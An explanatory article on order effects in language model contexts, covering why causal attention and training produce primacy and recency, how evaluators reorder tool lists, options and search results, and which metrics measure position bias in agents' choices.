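# Order effects in language model contexts and how they bias agents' choices

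## What order effects are and why language models have them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it, which is called the context. The context includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, any lists or documents, and whatever the model has already written. An order effect is any change in the model's output caused by rearranging the same content. For example, a model that doesn't recommend a hotel listed third may recommend it when the same description is listed first.

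An agent is a language model that acts through tools in repeated steps, with each step's result added to its context. For example, a user might ask an agent to move a dinner reservation by an hour. The context starts with a list of tools for searching reservations, editing them and sending messages. The model writes a call to the search tool, and ordinary software runs the search and appends the result, perhaps two bookings under the user's name. The model then writes a call to edit one of them, and the software appends that result too. The agent has now chosen from two lists, the tools and the bookings, and each had to be in some order. That order can decide the choice. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) reversed the list of orders or reservations on a customer's account. This reduced the share of runs in which agents without a plan opened the record that had originally been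 first by 63 to 98 percentage points.

Few of these orders were chosen to help the model. A tool list follows the developers' registry, so it may be sorted alphabetically or by date of entry. Search results follow a ranking, and retrieved documents usually follow a similarity score. Offers and messages from other agents appear in the order their senders finish. Conversation history is chronological, so the original request moves further back with every step. Sometimes the order depends only on how the data happens to be stored. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a test that added a second customer with the same name and zip code to the database in 87 retail tasks. Storage order determined what the agents' lookup tool displayed, so it affected the outcome before the model had anything to choose from. When the second customer came first, agents changed the wrong person's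 records and leaked that person's details.

The order of a list sometimes carries information. A good search engine puts better results first, so a model that favors the top results may be using the ranking sensibly. The same preference is a problem when the order of the list means nothing.

### Terms from research on people

Position bias is a systematic preference for items in a certain position, regardless of their content. A model can show order effects without position bias if its choices change with the order but don't favour any position on average. Primacy means giving more weight to what comes first, and recency means giving more weight to what comes last. Anchoring means that an estimate or offer shifts towards a value seen earlier.

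Psychologists developed these ideas in experiments that measured quite different things. The oldest work, which goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, is on memory. In a free-recall experiment, people see or hear a list and then repeat as many items as they can, in any order. Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect* describes Bennet Murdock's 1962 experiment, in which 103 psychology students received lists of 10 to 40 words, one word every one or two seconds. People in such experiments remember the first and last words best and the middle ones worst. A Stanford report, *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, offers an explanation from a study that recorded people rehearsing aloud. They rehearsed the early words more than the others, and they had often just rehearsed the last words when the test began.

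In the sixth experiment of Solomon Asch's *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), 34 people heard a person described as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and another 24 heard the same words in reverse order. Most of the first group pictured an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second pictured a "problem" whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. Asch then had a further 24 people judge both versions in turn, and 14 of them reported that their impression had changed. He argued that the first words set a direction and people fit the later ones to it, so that "impulsive" sounds spirited after "intelligent" and unstable after "envious". He distinguished this from primacy in Ebbinghaus's sense, which concerns memory, and forgetting plays little part with only six words.

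Order can also bias choices without any failure of memory. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) had people taste two to five wines one after another and then name the best, and found a large advantage for the first wine. A taster who switches favourites only when a new wine is clearly better will favour early wines, even if they remember every wine.

Testing a model's recall can miss a bias in its choices. Asking a model to repeat a list of twelve tools will show whether it overlooks the seventh, which is a retrieval problem. But a model that picks the first tool too often may still repeat all twelve correctly and pass the test.

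The classic account of anchoring is a 1974 article by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. Another of their experiments showed an order effect in the strictest sense. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust too little.

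Human order effects don't carry straight over to models. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) adapted Asch's experiment for three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six traits, but one candidate's list began with the good traits and the other's ended with them. When asked to choose between the two, GPT-4o picked the good-traits-first candidate in 65.5% of pairs, Gemini split evenly, and Claude always declined because the candidates were identical. Hämäläinen then had the models rate each candidate alone on a scale of one to five, which is closer to Asch's method, since each of his two main groups heard only one list. GPT-4o and Claude mostly gave equal ratings. Where the ratings differed, all three models tended to favour the candidate whose good traits came last, the opposite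 of what Asch's subjects did. Gemini rated that candidate higher in 59% of pairs and the other higher in 1.5%. The same model can therefore show primacy when choosing between candidates and recency when rating them separately, as GPT-4o did.

### Causal attention in a three-item list

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, its representation, and revises it through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token, in proportions that depend on their content. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) finds that only two components of a transformer can respond to the order of documents, because the rest treat a token the same way wherever it appears. These two are the causal mask, which lets each token draw information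 only from itself and the tokens before it, and position encoding, which makes attention depend on where tokens appear.

Take a list of three flights: A at 300 euros, B at 250 and C at 200.

1. The model processes flight A with only the instructions before it. The representation of A can hold the price, but nothing about how that price compares with the others.
2. The tokens of flight B can draw on A, so B's representation can register that B is the cheaper of the two.
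3. The tokens of flight C can draw on both, and C's representation can register that it is the cheapest of all.
4. The position from which the model writes its answer can attend to all three flights. What it finds for A, though, is a representation that took shape without B or C, and the mask applies in every layer, so no later layer repairs this.

If the list is reversed, the model reads C with no earlier price to compare it to, and by the time it reads A, it can represent A as the most expensive of the three. The facts are the same, but the internal states it uses to decide are different. In symbols, the state at position *t* depends only on the tokens up to *t*: *h*ₜ = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ). A good enough comparison at the last step could still cancel the difference, so the mask makes order effects possible but doesn't determine which item the model chooses.

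Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much this constraint lowers accuracy. They tested 21 open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four reading-comprehension datasets, in which each item has a passage, a question and four options. They ran each model with the passage before the question and options, and again with the passage after them. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, a gap of 14.7 points. The gap was 6 to 7 points on the two datasets with short passages and 21 to 25 points on the two with longer ones.

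Ok and Lee tested three explanations. If the passage-last format were simply unfamiliar, the gap between the formats should be larger for instruction-tuned models (which get extra training on requests and answers, where passages tend to come first) than for their untuned versions. The gaps were almost the same, 14.1 and 14.7 points, and giving five worked examples in the passage-last format recovered only 3.1 points. If the models lost track of the options while processing the passage, they should fail to repeat them, but they repeated them exactly in 94.7% of cases with the passage last, slightly more often than with the passage first. This shows the gap between recalling and choosing in language models, which could still repeat the options but chose among them much less well.

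The remaining explanation was the causal mask, which stops tokens from drawing on later ones. With the passage last, the option tokens cannot draw on it, and accuracy fell to about the level the models reached with no passage. Order made little difference for models that don't apply this mask to their input. The gap between the two orders was 2.3 points for Flan-T5, which processes its whole input in both directions before it writes, and 0.02 points for BERT and similar models. When Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage, accuracy dropped by 26.8 points. When they kept the passage last and repeated the options after it, so that the second copy could draw on the passage, accuracy rose by 8.2 points. Copying option representations from a passage-first run into a passage-last run raised accuracy by 6.0 points.

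The evidence that the mask is a main cause is strong, but it doesn't fully support Ok and Lee's conclusion that they had ruled out the other explanations. Untuned models have also learned from text in which passages tend to precede questions, so comparing tuned and untuned versions provides little evidence about the role of pretraining. BERT may have shown a near-zero gap only because it was guessing in both orders, since Ok and Lee liken its results to those of small models that scored near chance. Blocking attention reduced accuracy to 42.5%, well below the passage-last score it was meant to imitate, so it disrupted more than the one pathway. The two repairs recovered around half of the loss. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that can attend in both directions within a block of text, provides better support because it performs the task and shows almost no gap.

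The constraint also affects current commercial models. Gemini 3 Flash, with its thinking mode off, lost 11.8 points when the passage came last. An instruction to reason step by step cut the loss to 2.0 points, which fits the explanation, because the reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt and can attend to all of it. In the open models, the same instruction only halved the gap. An agent's tool descriptions usually come before the user's request, much as the options come before the passage in the worse of Ok and Lee's two orders. Ok and Lee did not test tool lists, but the model's representation of a tool description cannot include information from a request that comes after it.

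### How layers favour the ends of a context

Blocked access explains why order matters, but not why accuracy in many question-answering tests follows a U-shaped curve, highest when the relevant information comes first or last. To explain the curve, we have to follow information through several of the model's layers.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) starts from an untrained network. Each token spreads its attention about evenly over every token the mask permits, so the third token gives a third of its attention to each of the first three. If each of the three flights is treated as a single token, the last token is an even mixture of A, B and C after one layer. In the second layer it averages three states: one is all A, one is half A and half B, and one is a third of each. Flight A now accounts for 61% of the result, and a third layer raises that to 79%.

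Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's output to the token's existing state instead of replacing it, so part of that state carries over unchanged. If half of it carries over at each layer, the last item regains much of its share and the middle item ends up with the smallest share.

| Share of influence on the last token | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
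| Attention only, 1 layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Attention only, 2 layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Attention only, 3 layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Half passes straight through, 2 layers | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Half passes straight through, 3 layers | 45% | 25% | 30% |

The upper rows are a small example of a theorem. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a causal network made only of attention layers, the first token's influence approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of what the text means. This does not happen in trained models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to residual connections, which the attention-only theory leaves out. The paper estimates how much of a token's state passes straight through each layer, and uses this to predict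 the influence of each position. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average mismatch between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

Position encodings also affect which tokens have the most influence. A decay mask subtracts a penalty from the attention score in proportion to the distance between two tokens. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that grows with position. Wu and colleagues showed that both can favour nearby tokens within a layer, RoPE more gently, and that this works against the build-up of influence at the start of the context. For a decay mask of strength *m* and a network of *t* layers, the most influential token is about *t*/(*e*ᵐ − 1) positions back, so it moves towards the start as layers are added and towards the end as the decay gets stronger. With *m* at 0.1,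 it is about 190 tokens back in a network of 20 layers and 380 in one of 40.

Theorists agree on what causes primacy but less on what causes recency. *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon* (2026) derives recency from the positional term. Chowdhury attributes it to the residual connections, and a direct test supports him: an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network had the same U-shaped profile of influence with and without RoPE. Herasimchyk and colleagues allow for both causes. All of these results concern how strongly a change at one position affects the last position. Chowdhury warns that this does not directly measure whether a model retrieves a fact. It is an even less direct measure of whether an agent picks a tool.

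Order effects don't depend on attention. Processing text from left to right seems to be enough to produce them. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) studied Mamba, which has no attention and instead carries a running summary forward from token to token. Mamba also recalled the first and last facts in a list best. The summary fades with each step, which accounts for recency. A small set of channels keeps the earliest input, and disabling those channels damaged recall of the first fact. In Ok and Lee's test, a Mamba model with 7 billion parameters lost 18.5 points when the passage came last, more than transformers lost on average.

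### The part that training plays

Architecture gives a network its starting tendencies, and training can strengthen or reverse them. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained language models on two memory tests from psychology, using lists of 64 items. The models were two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama, all with random initial weights. In free recall, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In running span, it had to reproduce only the last one to seven items, so the end of the list mattered most.

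Models trained on free recall became almost perfect at it and began their answers at the start of the list. Those trained on running span favoured the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks produced the U-shaped curve. The Llama model trained on both still recalled nearly everything, and the only change was that its answers sometimes began at the start of the list and sometimes at the end. Results were similar in a version of the experiment where the models filled gaps in a sequence, which is closer to ordinary language-model training.

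Recency therefore depended on what the data required. Primacy is more surprising, because free recall doesn't reward the first item more than the others. Salvatore and colleagues tested two other architectures on the same task. A recurrent network, which also works from left to right, showed strong primacy. T5, an encoder-decoder that processes the whole list in both directions before it answers, was about equally likely to start recalling from any position. They concluded that primacy comes largely from autoregressive design, in which a model produces each token from the ones before it. When they disrupted layers containing attention sinks, where the first token receives most of the attention, free recall got worse, especially for the first item, but running span barely changed.

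This can be reconciled with the claim that recency is present before any training. Chowdhury's measurements show that the last position starts with a strong influence on the output, and Salvatore's free-recall models show that this influence need not persist as a preference when favouring the last position doesn't help on the training data. Wu and colleagues saw something similar in a small attention-only network. When the training answers were spread evenly over all positions, the network still favoured early items, and more layers strengthened this preference. The U-shape appeared only when the training answers were at the two ends and the network had a position encoding.

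The most direct manipulation of training data comes from research on search. Many agents get their documents from a dense retriever, a model that turns queries and documents into vectors and ranks the documents by similarity to the query. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight different base models on matched sets of about 41,000 examples, in which the relevant passage was always at the beginning of the document, always in the middle or always at the end. All eight, including four encoders with no causal mask, came to favour documents with the relevant passage in the position used in their training. Training on an even spread of positions cut the sensitivity to position by 56 to 87% on tests built to detect it.

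Yu and colleagues varied the position of a passage within a document, not the position of a document in a list, and their largest model had 1.1 billion parameters. Still, the skew they created on purpose also occurs by accident, because news articles and many documents in standard retrieval training sets put the important facts first. Two models of the same design can have opposite position biases because they were trained on different data. When a commercial model's training data are secret, the only way to find the direction of its bias is to test it.

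## Choosing what to reorder and which orders to run

A test for order effects starts with a list of everything in the context that comes in some order. For the agent that moves a dinner reservation, the list includes the tools, the bookings the search returns and the fields within each booking. Other agents also receive worked examples, retrieved documents or messages from several speakers.

Some lists are easy to miss because they look like part of the instructions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, studied prompts that ask a model to grade a text. These prompts contain a list of possible scores with their descriptions, and often a list of criteria such as coherence and fluency. Most of the six open models tested favoured scores at a particular position in the list, some the first and some the last. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria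 at once, a criterion's position significantly changed its score in 58 of 60 tests, by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Shuffling only the list of scores would not have removed the effect of the order of the criteria.

### Which orders carry meaning

The next step is to decide which of these orders are arbitrary. Survey researchers make the same decision. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* explains that Pew randomizes a list of election issues but keeps a scale such as "excellent, good, only fair, poor" in sequence, because the sequence helps people place their answer. Pew can still reverse the scale for half of the respondents. By this standard, Xu and colleagues went too far when they also rotated the scores into orders such as 3, 4, 5, 1, 2. Some of the effect they measured may come from putting the scores out of sequence.

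The order of items in an agent's context usually carries meaning, because it can show when events happened or which steps depend on others. If someone shuffles a log of address changes that has no dates, the agent can no longer tell which address is current, so a wrong answer would not be evidence of bias. Swapping the steps in "export the file, then delete it" changes the request.

Rankings are harder to classify, because shuffling search results removes the information in their order. One solution is to write each result's relevance score next to it before shuffling, which keeps that information in the text. Another is to shuffle only results with nearly equal scores. Any statement to the agent that the best results come first must be removed, because it would now be false.

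Shuffling can also break references elsewhere in the context, such as "the second document" or "all of the above". The answer key has to be updated to match the new order of the options.

### Position, label and neighbours

In a multiple-choice list, the last option usually also has the last letter, so a single order cannot show whether a model favors the letter or the position. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions about scientific papers chose D, the last option, for 22 of 50 questions, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. To reduce this bias, *PageRecall* asked each question with the option texts in their original, reversed and rotated orders, then took a majority vote. This helps average out the preference but doesn't identify its cause, because the letters stayed in their places. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*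 (2025) acknowledges the same limit for a test that moved the correct answer into each of the four places.

An evaluator has to separate the option letters from their positions to tell letter bias from position bias. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) describes shuffling the letters, so that B can label the first option or the last, and removing them, so that the model answers with the text of an option. In the models of that time, shuffling the letters hardly changed the bias towards particular letters, while removing them reduced the bias notably. The letters were therefore a main cause of the bias, though some position bias remained and varied irregularly between models and tasks.

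A newer test suggests the opposite. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the options from a Ukrainian examination for judges but hid the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option in 9.2% of cases with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. It chose the last option in 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% of cases, a wider spread. Ovcharov concluded that the bias was "positional first and token-dependent second". But changing the type of label is a weaker test than shuffling the labels, because each set still ran in its usual order. A model that avoids the first label of any series would give the same result as one that avoids the first position.

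Removing labels can also change the task. *Hearing the Order* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models that take both audio and text. Without letters, Phi-4-multimodal's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 65.3% to 58.2%, and its answers became slightly more skewed towards certain options. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that when models write multiple-choice questions, removing the letters makes them put the correct answer first more often.

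Tools are easier in this respect because a tool's name moves with its description. The name is tied to a position only if the list is always alphabetical. Search results numbered from 1 have the same problem as lettered options, and using random identifiers instead solves it.

A model's judgment of an item can also depend on the items next to it. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals one after another, in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this gap could arise without any such influence, because once a weak proposal has been judged, the remaining ones are slightly better on average. But the effect persisted in all three models when Li and Ding controlled for each proposal's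 quality. In surveys, neighbouring questions can make people's answers to them more different or more similar. Pew found 45% support for legal agreements for same-sex couples when the question followed one about marriage, and 37% when it didn't.

### Comparing the schemes

After choosing which lists to reorder, the evaluator decides which orders to run. Running every possible order is rarely practical for lists of more than four or five items, because the number of orders grows quickly with the length of the list.

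| Scheme | Orders for 5 items | Orders for 8 items | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 1 | 1 | Each item keeps its place, so quality and position are inseparable |
| An order and its reverse | 2 | 2 | Each item visits at most two places, and the middle item of an odd list never moves |
| Rotation | 5 | 8 | Almost all neighbours stay together |
| Rotation, plus the same orders reversed | 10 | 16 | Most pairs of items never become neighbours |
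| Williams design | 10 | 8 | Influence from items further back than the previous one |
| A new random order for each trial | One per trial | One per trial | Places and neighbours balance only on average |
| All permutations | 120 | 40,320 | No order, but the cost is usually too high |

A Williams design is a set of orders in which each item stands equally often in each place and comes directly after every other item equally often. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, developed it for experiments that apply several treatments in succession to the same subject. It takes *n* orders for an even number of items *n*, and 2*n* for an odd number. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* gives both kinds of set for four items:

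| Run | Rotation | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | A B C D |
| 2 | B C D A | B D A C |
| 3 | C D A B | C A D B |
| 4 | D A B C | D C B A |

In both sets, each item appears once in each position. But in the rotation, B directly follows A in three of the four runs and never directly follows C or D, while in the Williams design it directly follows each of the other items once.

This difference can make an agent appear to have a preference that it doesn't have. Suppose that only tools A and B suit a task, and the agent takes whichever it reads first. A comes before B in three of the four rotated orders, so the agent picks A in 75% of runs. With eight tools and the same two side by side, it picks A in 87.5% of runs. An evaluator might conclude that A has the better description. In the Williams design, A comes before B in two of the four runs, so the agent picks each tool equally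 often. Adding the reversed orders to a rotation also solves this problem, but it doubles the number of runs. BiasBusters, a benchmark of tool choice, uses plain rotation.

A Williams design for an even number of items takes a minute to write. The manual for the statistics package SAS starts the six-item version with 1 2 6 3 5 4. Each later row adds one to every number in the row above, except that 6 becomes 1, so the second row is 2 3 1 4 6 5. For eight items, the first row is 1 2 8 3 7 4 6 5. The R function documented in *Construction of Williams Designs* generates the orders for any number of items.

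Balancing direct neighbours may not be enough. In Li and Ding's experiment, only the previous decision influenced Gemini, but the previous three influenced Claude Haiku 4.5. Williams also described designs that balance items further back. They need *n*(*n* − 1) orders when *n* is a prime or a power of a prime, so five items need 20 orders and eight need 56.

If a list has one correct item, it can be enough to move that item through every place while the others keep their relative order. Ovcharov did this with 400 of the examination questions, again hiding the question text. Sonnet 4.6 chose the correct option 12.2% of the time when that option came first and 65.0% when it came last. If a model ignored the content, it would pick each place at a fixed rate, so its accuracies for the four places would add up to 100%. Sonnet's added up to 142.7%, so it was responding to the content as well as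 the position. This design takes only *n* runs for a list of *n* items, but it is a poor way to compare the wrong options because it doesn't balance their positions.

### How much balance is worth

Using several different orders matters more than balancing them exactly. Xu and colleagues graded each text ten times with balanced orders, ten times with random orders and ten times with one order repeated. In 10 of 12 comparisons, they found no detectable difference between balanced and random orders in how well the average score agreed with human ratings. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8% of the improvement from ten balanced orders, while three different orders gave 70% and five gave 87%.

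Li and Ding found a modest benefit from exact balance in simulations of two model judges looking for the best of six items. The judge whose decisions depended strongly on position found the best item 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points more often with a Williams design than with random orders. The design made no detectable difference for the other judge. Li and Ding expect the benefit to shrink in longer lists, because most of the position effect came from the first position. Both studies concern graders rather than agents that choose tools. For an even number of items, a Williams design needs no more orders than rotation, so there is little reason not to use it.

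Ovcharov drew eight random orders for each four-option question and got only 6.9 distinct ones on average. When the model is set to always pick its most likely next token, a repeated order usually produces the same answer, so drawing orders without replacement avoids wasted runs. Using one random order for every trial is worse. Li and Ding point out that the results then settle on values that depend on which order was drawn, and running more trials doesn't correct them.

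Four items have only 24 permutations, so running all of them is feasible. Lin and colleagues took a majority vote over the four rotations of each question and another over all 24 permutations. The accuracy of Phi-4-multimodal on one audio benchmark rose from 43.2% with the original order to 48.6% with rotation and 51.5% with all permutations. Using all permutations also gives six times as many votes as rotation, so the last figure doesn't show how much the additional orders themselves contributed. Even rotation adds many runs on a large test. In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) rotated the correct option in a benchmark about genes, which turned their sample of 2,710 questions into 9,010 runs per model. For an agent, each run could be a series of tool calls.

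Whichever reordering scheme is used, the evaluator should save the item chosen in each order as well as the average result. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an order-insensitive model as one whose total performance on a dataset stays about the same under any permutation of the documents or options. A model could meet this definition even if a new order made it miss ten questions it had answered correctly, as long as it also answered correctly ten it had missed. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) therefore measures sensitivity to permutation separately from position bias.

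### What evaluation software offers

According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), standard software for multiple-choice tests scores each question in one fixed order. The small models in that study chose the first-listed letter about 95% of the time, whatever the options were. For such a model, a majority vote over four rotations would mostly produce ties. The study instead summed each option's log-probability across the rotations. If the bias toward a position is the same whatever text appears there, it adds the same amount to every option's total and cancels out.

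Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, can shuffle the answer options when it loads a dataset. According to UK AISI's *Datasets* documentation, it updates the correct answer to match and accepts a seed that makes the shuffle reproducible. Each question gets one order per load, so running several orders means loading the data several times, each with a different seed. Inspect's separate setting for shuffling samples changes the order in which test cases run and leaves the contents of each case unchanged.

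Another framework, OpenCompass, can run the four rotations of a question or all 24 permutations. According to its *CircularEval* page, OpenCompass reports ordinary accuracy and a strict score, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order. A model that always picks A gets 25% on the ordinary measure and zero on the strict one. The strict score also falls as the number of orders rises, even without an order effect. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right in each order would score 66% over four orders and 8% over 24.

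Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, added a tool to Inspect that runs every order of the answers. In 24,000 calls to four models on five subjects from MMLU, a common multiple-choice test, Tamba could detect position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The strongest models score above that range on MMLU, so finding no bias on it is weak evidence that they have none. To test a model for position bias, an evaluator needs questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.

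These functions all reorder answer options. To reorder tools, documents or search results, an evaluator has to add code between the source of the list and the model.

### Decisions for agents

The evaluator has to decide whether the tool list keeps the same order throughout an episode, which is one run of an agent from the user's request to its last action. In deployed agents, the order normally stays the same. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that servers return their tools in the same order every time. A stable order makes prompt caching more effective, because the model can reuse its processing of a context's beginning only if that beginning hasn't changed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the tool order used to vary between turns within a session, which broke the cache. OpenAI's *Fix cache hit rate by making MCP tools order deterministic*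 changed Codex to sort the tools by name.

Drawing one tool order per episode and keeping it is therefore more realistic than reshuffling before every step, and cheaper to run. All the tool choices in an episode then share that order, so twenty choices are not twenty independent tests of it. Reshuffling gives more varied evidence about single choices, but the outcome of the episode can't be attributed to any one order.

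Lists that arrive during the episode, such as search results, need their own shuffles. If the test reverses the tools and the results together, it can't show which of them mattered. Running every combination of four rotations for three lists would take 64 episodes per task, so independent random orders at each stage are usually more practical. When an agent repeats a search, it should get the results in the same order, because otherwise it may infer that the data have changed.

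Later lists also depend on earlier choices. An agent that opens a different booking at the second step may never reach the list that the evaluator wanted to test at the third. The evaluator can avoid this by saving the context just before a choice and running the model again from there, changing only the order of that list. The evaluator still needs to run complete episodes to see whether the choice affects the outcome, because an agent may notice that it has opened the wrong booking and go back.

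When an evaluation compares models, they should all get the same orders. Otherwise, one model may do better because the right tool happened to come first more often. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used ten Williams orders for a list of ten therapeutic frameworks and ran each order three times on each of 15 clinical cases. Every model got the same orders on every case, which took 450 runs per model. Keeping the orders the same takes more planning with agents, since two models may run different searches. The evaluator can compute the seed for the shuffle from the task and the text of the search, so that identical searches return results in the same order for every model.

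The seed has to be recoverable. Ovcharov's program derived its seeds from Python's built-in hash for text, which by default changes each time Python starts, so nobody can reproduce his selection of questions exactly. The study of sixteen models recorded its seed and digital fingerprints of the prompt template and the cases. For agents, the log should also contain each list exactly as the model received it, because a tool may cut or filter the list after the shuffle. In the retail test, for example, storage order determined which customer the lookup displayed.

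### Average behaviour and behaviour in use

The right set of orders depends on what the evaluation is for. To find out whether an agent prefers one supplier to another, or which of two models chooses better tools, the evaluator needs to average results over many orders. An estimate of how often an agent will make mistakes in deployment needs the orders that will occur in deployment.

The two results can differ considerably. Suppose an agent picks the correct one of four tools in 95% of runs when that tool comes first and in 75% when it comes anywhere else. Its average over a balanced set of orders is 80%, but no user with a fixed list would see that figure. If the list puts the correct tool third, the agent picks it in 75% of runs.

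To measure how an agent behaves in use, the evaluator should copy the real list and run it many times. Most tool server developers default to alphabetical order, according to the conference slides *Why Agents Make Different Decisions*. Where the order varies, as in search results, the evaluator can take orders from logs of real searches. A result for a fixed list holds only until the list changes. In an alphabetical list, adding a tool whose name begins with A can move every other tool down one place, and the evaluator then has to run the test again.

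Averaging over orders doesn't make the agent less biased. Pew similarly notes that randomizing the options in a survey spreads the order effect evenly over them but doesn't eliminate it. An agent that favours the first tool listed will still do so after passing a balanced comparison, and in use the same tool may always be listed first.

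## Measuring the effect and separating it from noise

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 100 tasks, each with a list of four tools of which one is correct, and runs every task in the four rotations of its list. In 80 tasks, the agent picks the correct tool every time. In the other 20, it always takes the first tool listed. Four common measures summarize these 400 runs:

| Measure | Formula | This agent |
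|---|---|---|
| First-slot share | *P*₁ | 40% |
| Total variation distance from even shares | ½ Σ abs(*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*) | 15% |
| Best minus worst accuracy | max *A*ᵢ − min *A*ᵢ | 20 points |
| Flip rate | *F*/*N* | 20% |

*K* is the number of positions, *P*ᵢ is the share of choices that fall on position *i*, and *A*ᵢ is the accuracy when the correct tool is at position *i*. *F* is the number of tasks, out of *N*, in which the chosen tool changes with the order.

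The first position gets 40% of the choices and each of the others gets 20%. The total variation distance from an even 25% split is half of 15 + 5 + 5 + 5, or 15%, which is the proportion of choices that would have to move to make the shares equal. Accuracy is 100% when the correct tool comes first and 80% when it comes anywhere else. The difference between best and worst accuracy, here 20 percentage points, is a popular measure in question answering, and *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* uses it.

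With two options, the total variation distance is how far the first-slot share is from 50%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports this figure for 21 models that judge pairs of answers, and it ranges from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Because the distance has no sign, it doesn't show whether a judge favours the first or second answer.

A fifth measure, the conditional logit model, estimates the effect of position separately from the appeal of each item. It gives each item *j* a quality *q*ⱼ and each position a coefficient *b*, and sets the probability of choosing the item to

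*P*(*j*) = exp(*q*ⱼ + *b* of *j*'s position) / the sum of the same expression over all items.

One position is the reference, with *b* = 0. If the first of two positions has a coefficient of 0.69, being listed first doubles the odds of being chosen, since *e*^0.69 is about 2. Between two equally good tools, the one listed first is then chosen 67% of the time. A tool that would win 90% of the time without a position effect wins 95% of the time when it is first and 82% when it is second. Being listed first instead of second therefore adds 33 percentage points when the tools are equally good, but only 13 when one is this much better. ACES, a mock online shop for testing shopping agents, reports its position effects as such coefficients.

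A logit model with a single position coefficient is misleading when position matters more in some tasks than in others. For the agent in the table, position fully determines the choice in 20 tasks and has no effect in the other 80, so the coefficient would not describe either group.

The first-slot share has a related weakness, because it depends on how close the options are. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had models recommend one of two matched products. At equal prices and with no sales claim on either product, every model recommended the one listed first almost every time. The researchers then raised the price of the first-listed product until each model chose it only half the time. The premium required was at most 3.2% for the models most sensitive to price, but 14.0% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro. A first-slot share near 100% can therefore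 come from a strong bias or from a weak bias between nearly equal options.

### When an average of 50% isn't indifference

Balanced orders keep position from favouring any one item, but they can also hide a position bias. An agent that always takes the first of two tools picks tool A only when A comes first, which is half the runs. Its average for A is 50%, the same as for an agent that chooses at random.

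In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found that averaging over swapped answer letters can hide a model's preference for one letter. They tested nine models' values with 18 dilemmas, asking each dilemma 20 times with the original answer letters and 20 times with the letters swapped. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Because B stood for each value half the time, the model appears perfectly balanced between the two values on average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same letter most often before and after the swap on all 18 dilemmas. It scored 0.06, the lowest of the nine models, on an index from 0 for evenly split choices to 1 for completely consistent ones. With reasoning enabled, it scored 0.63 and repeated its letter on only 22% of the dilemmas.

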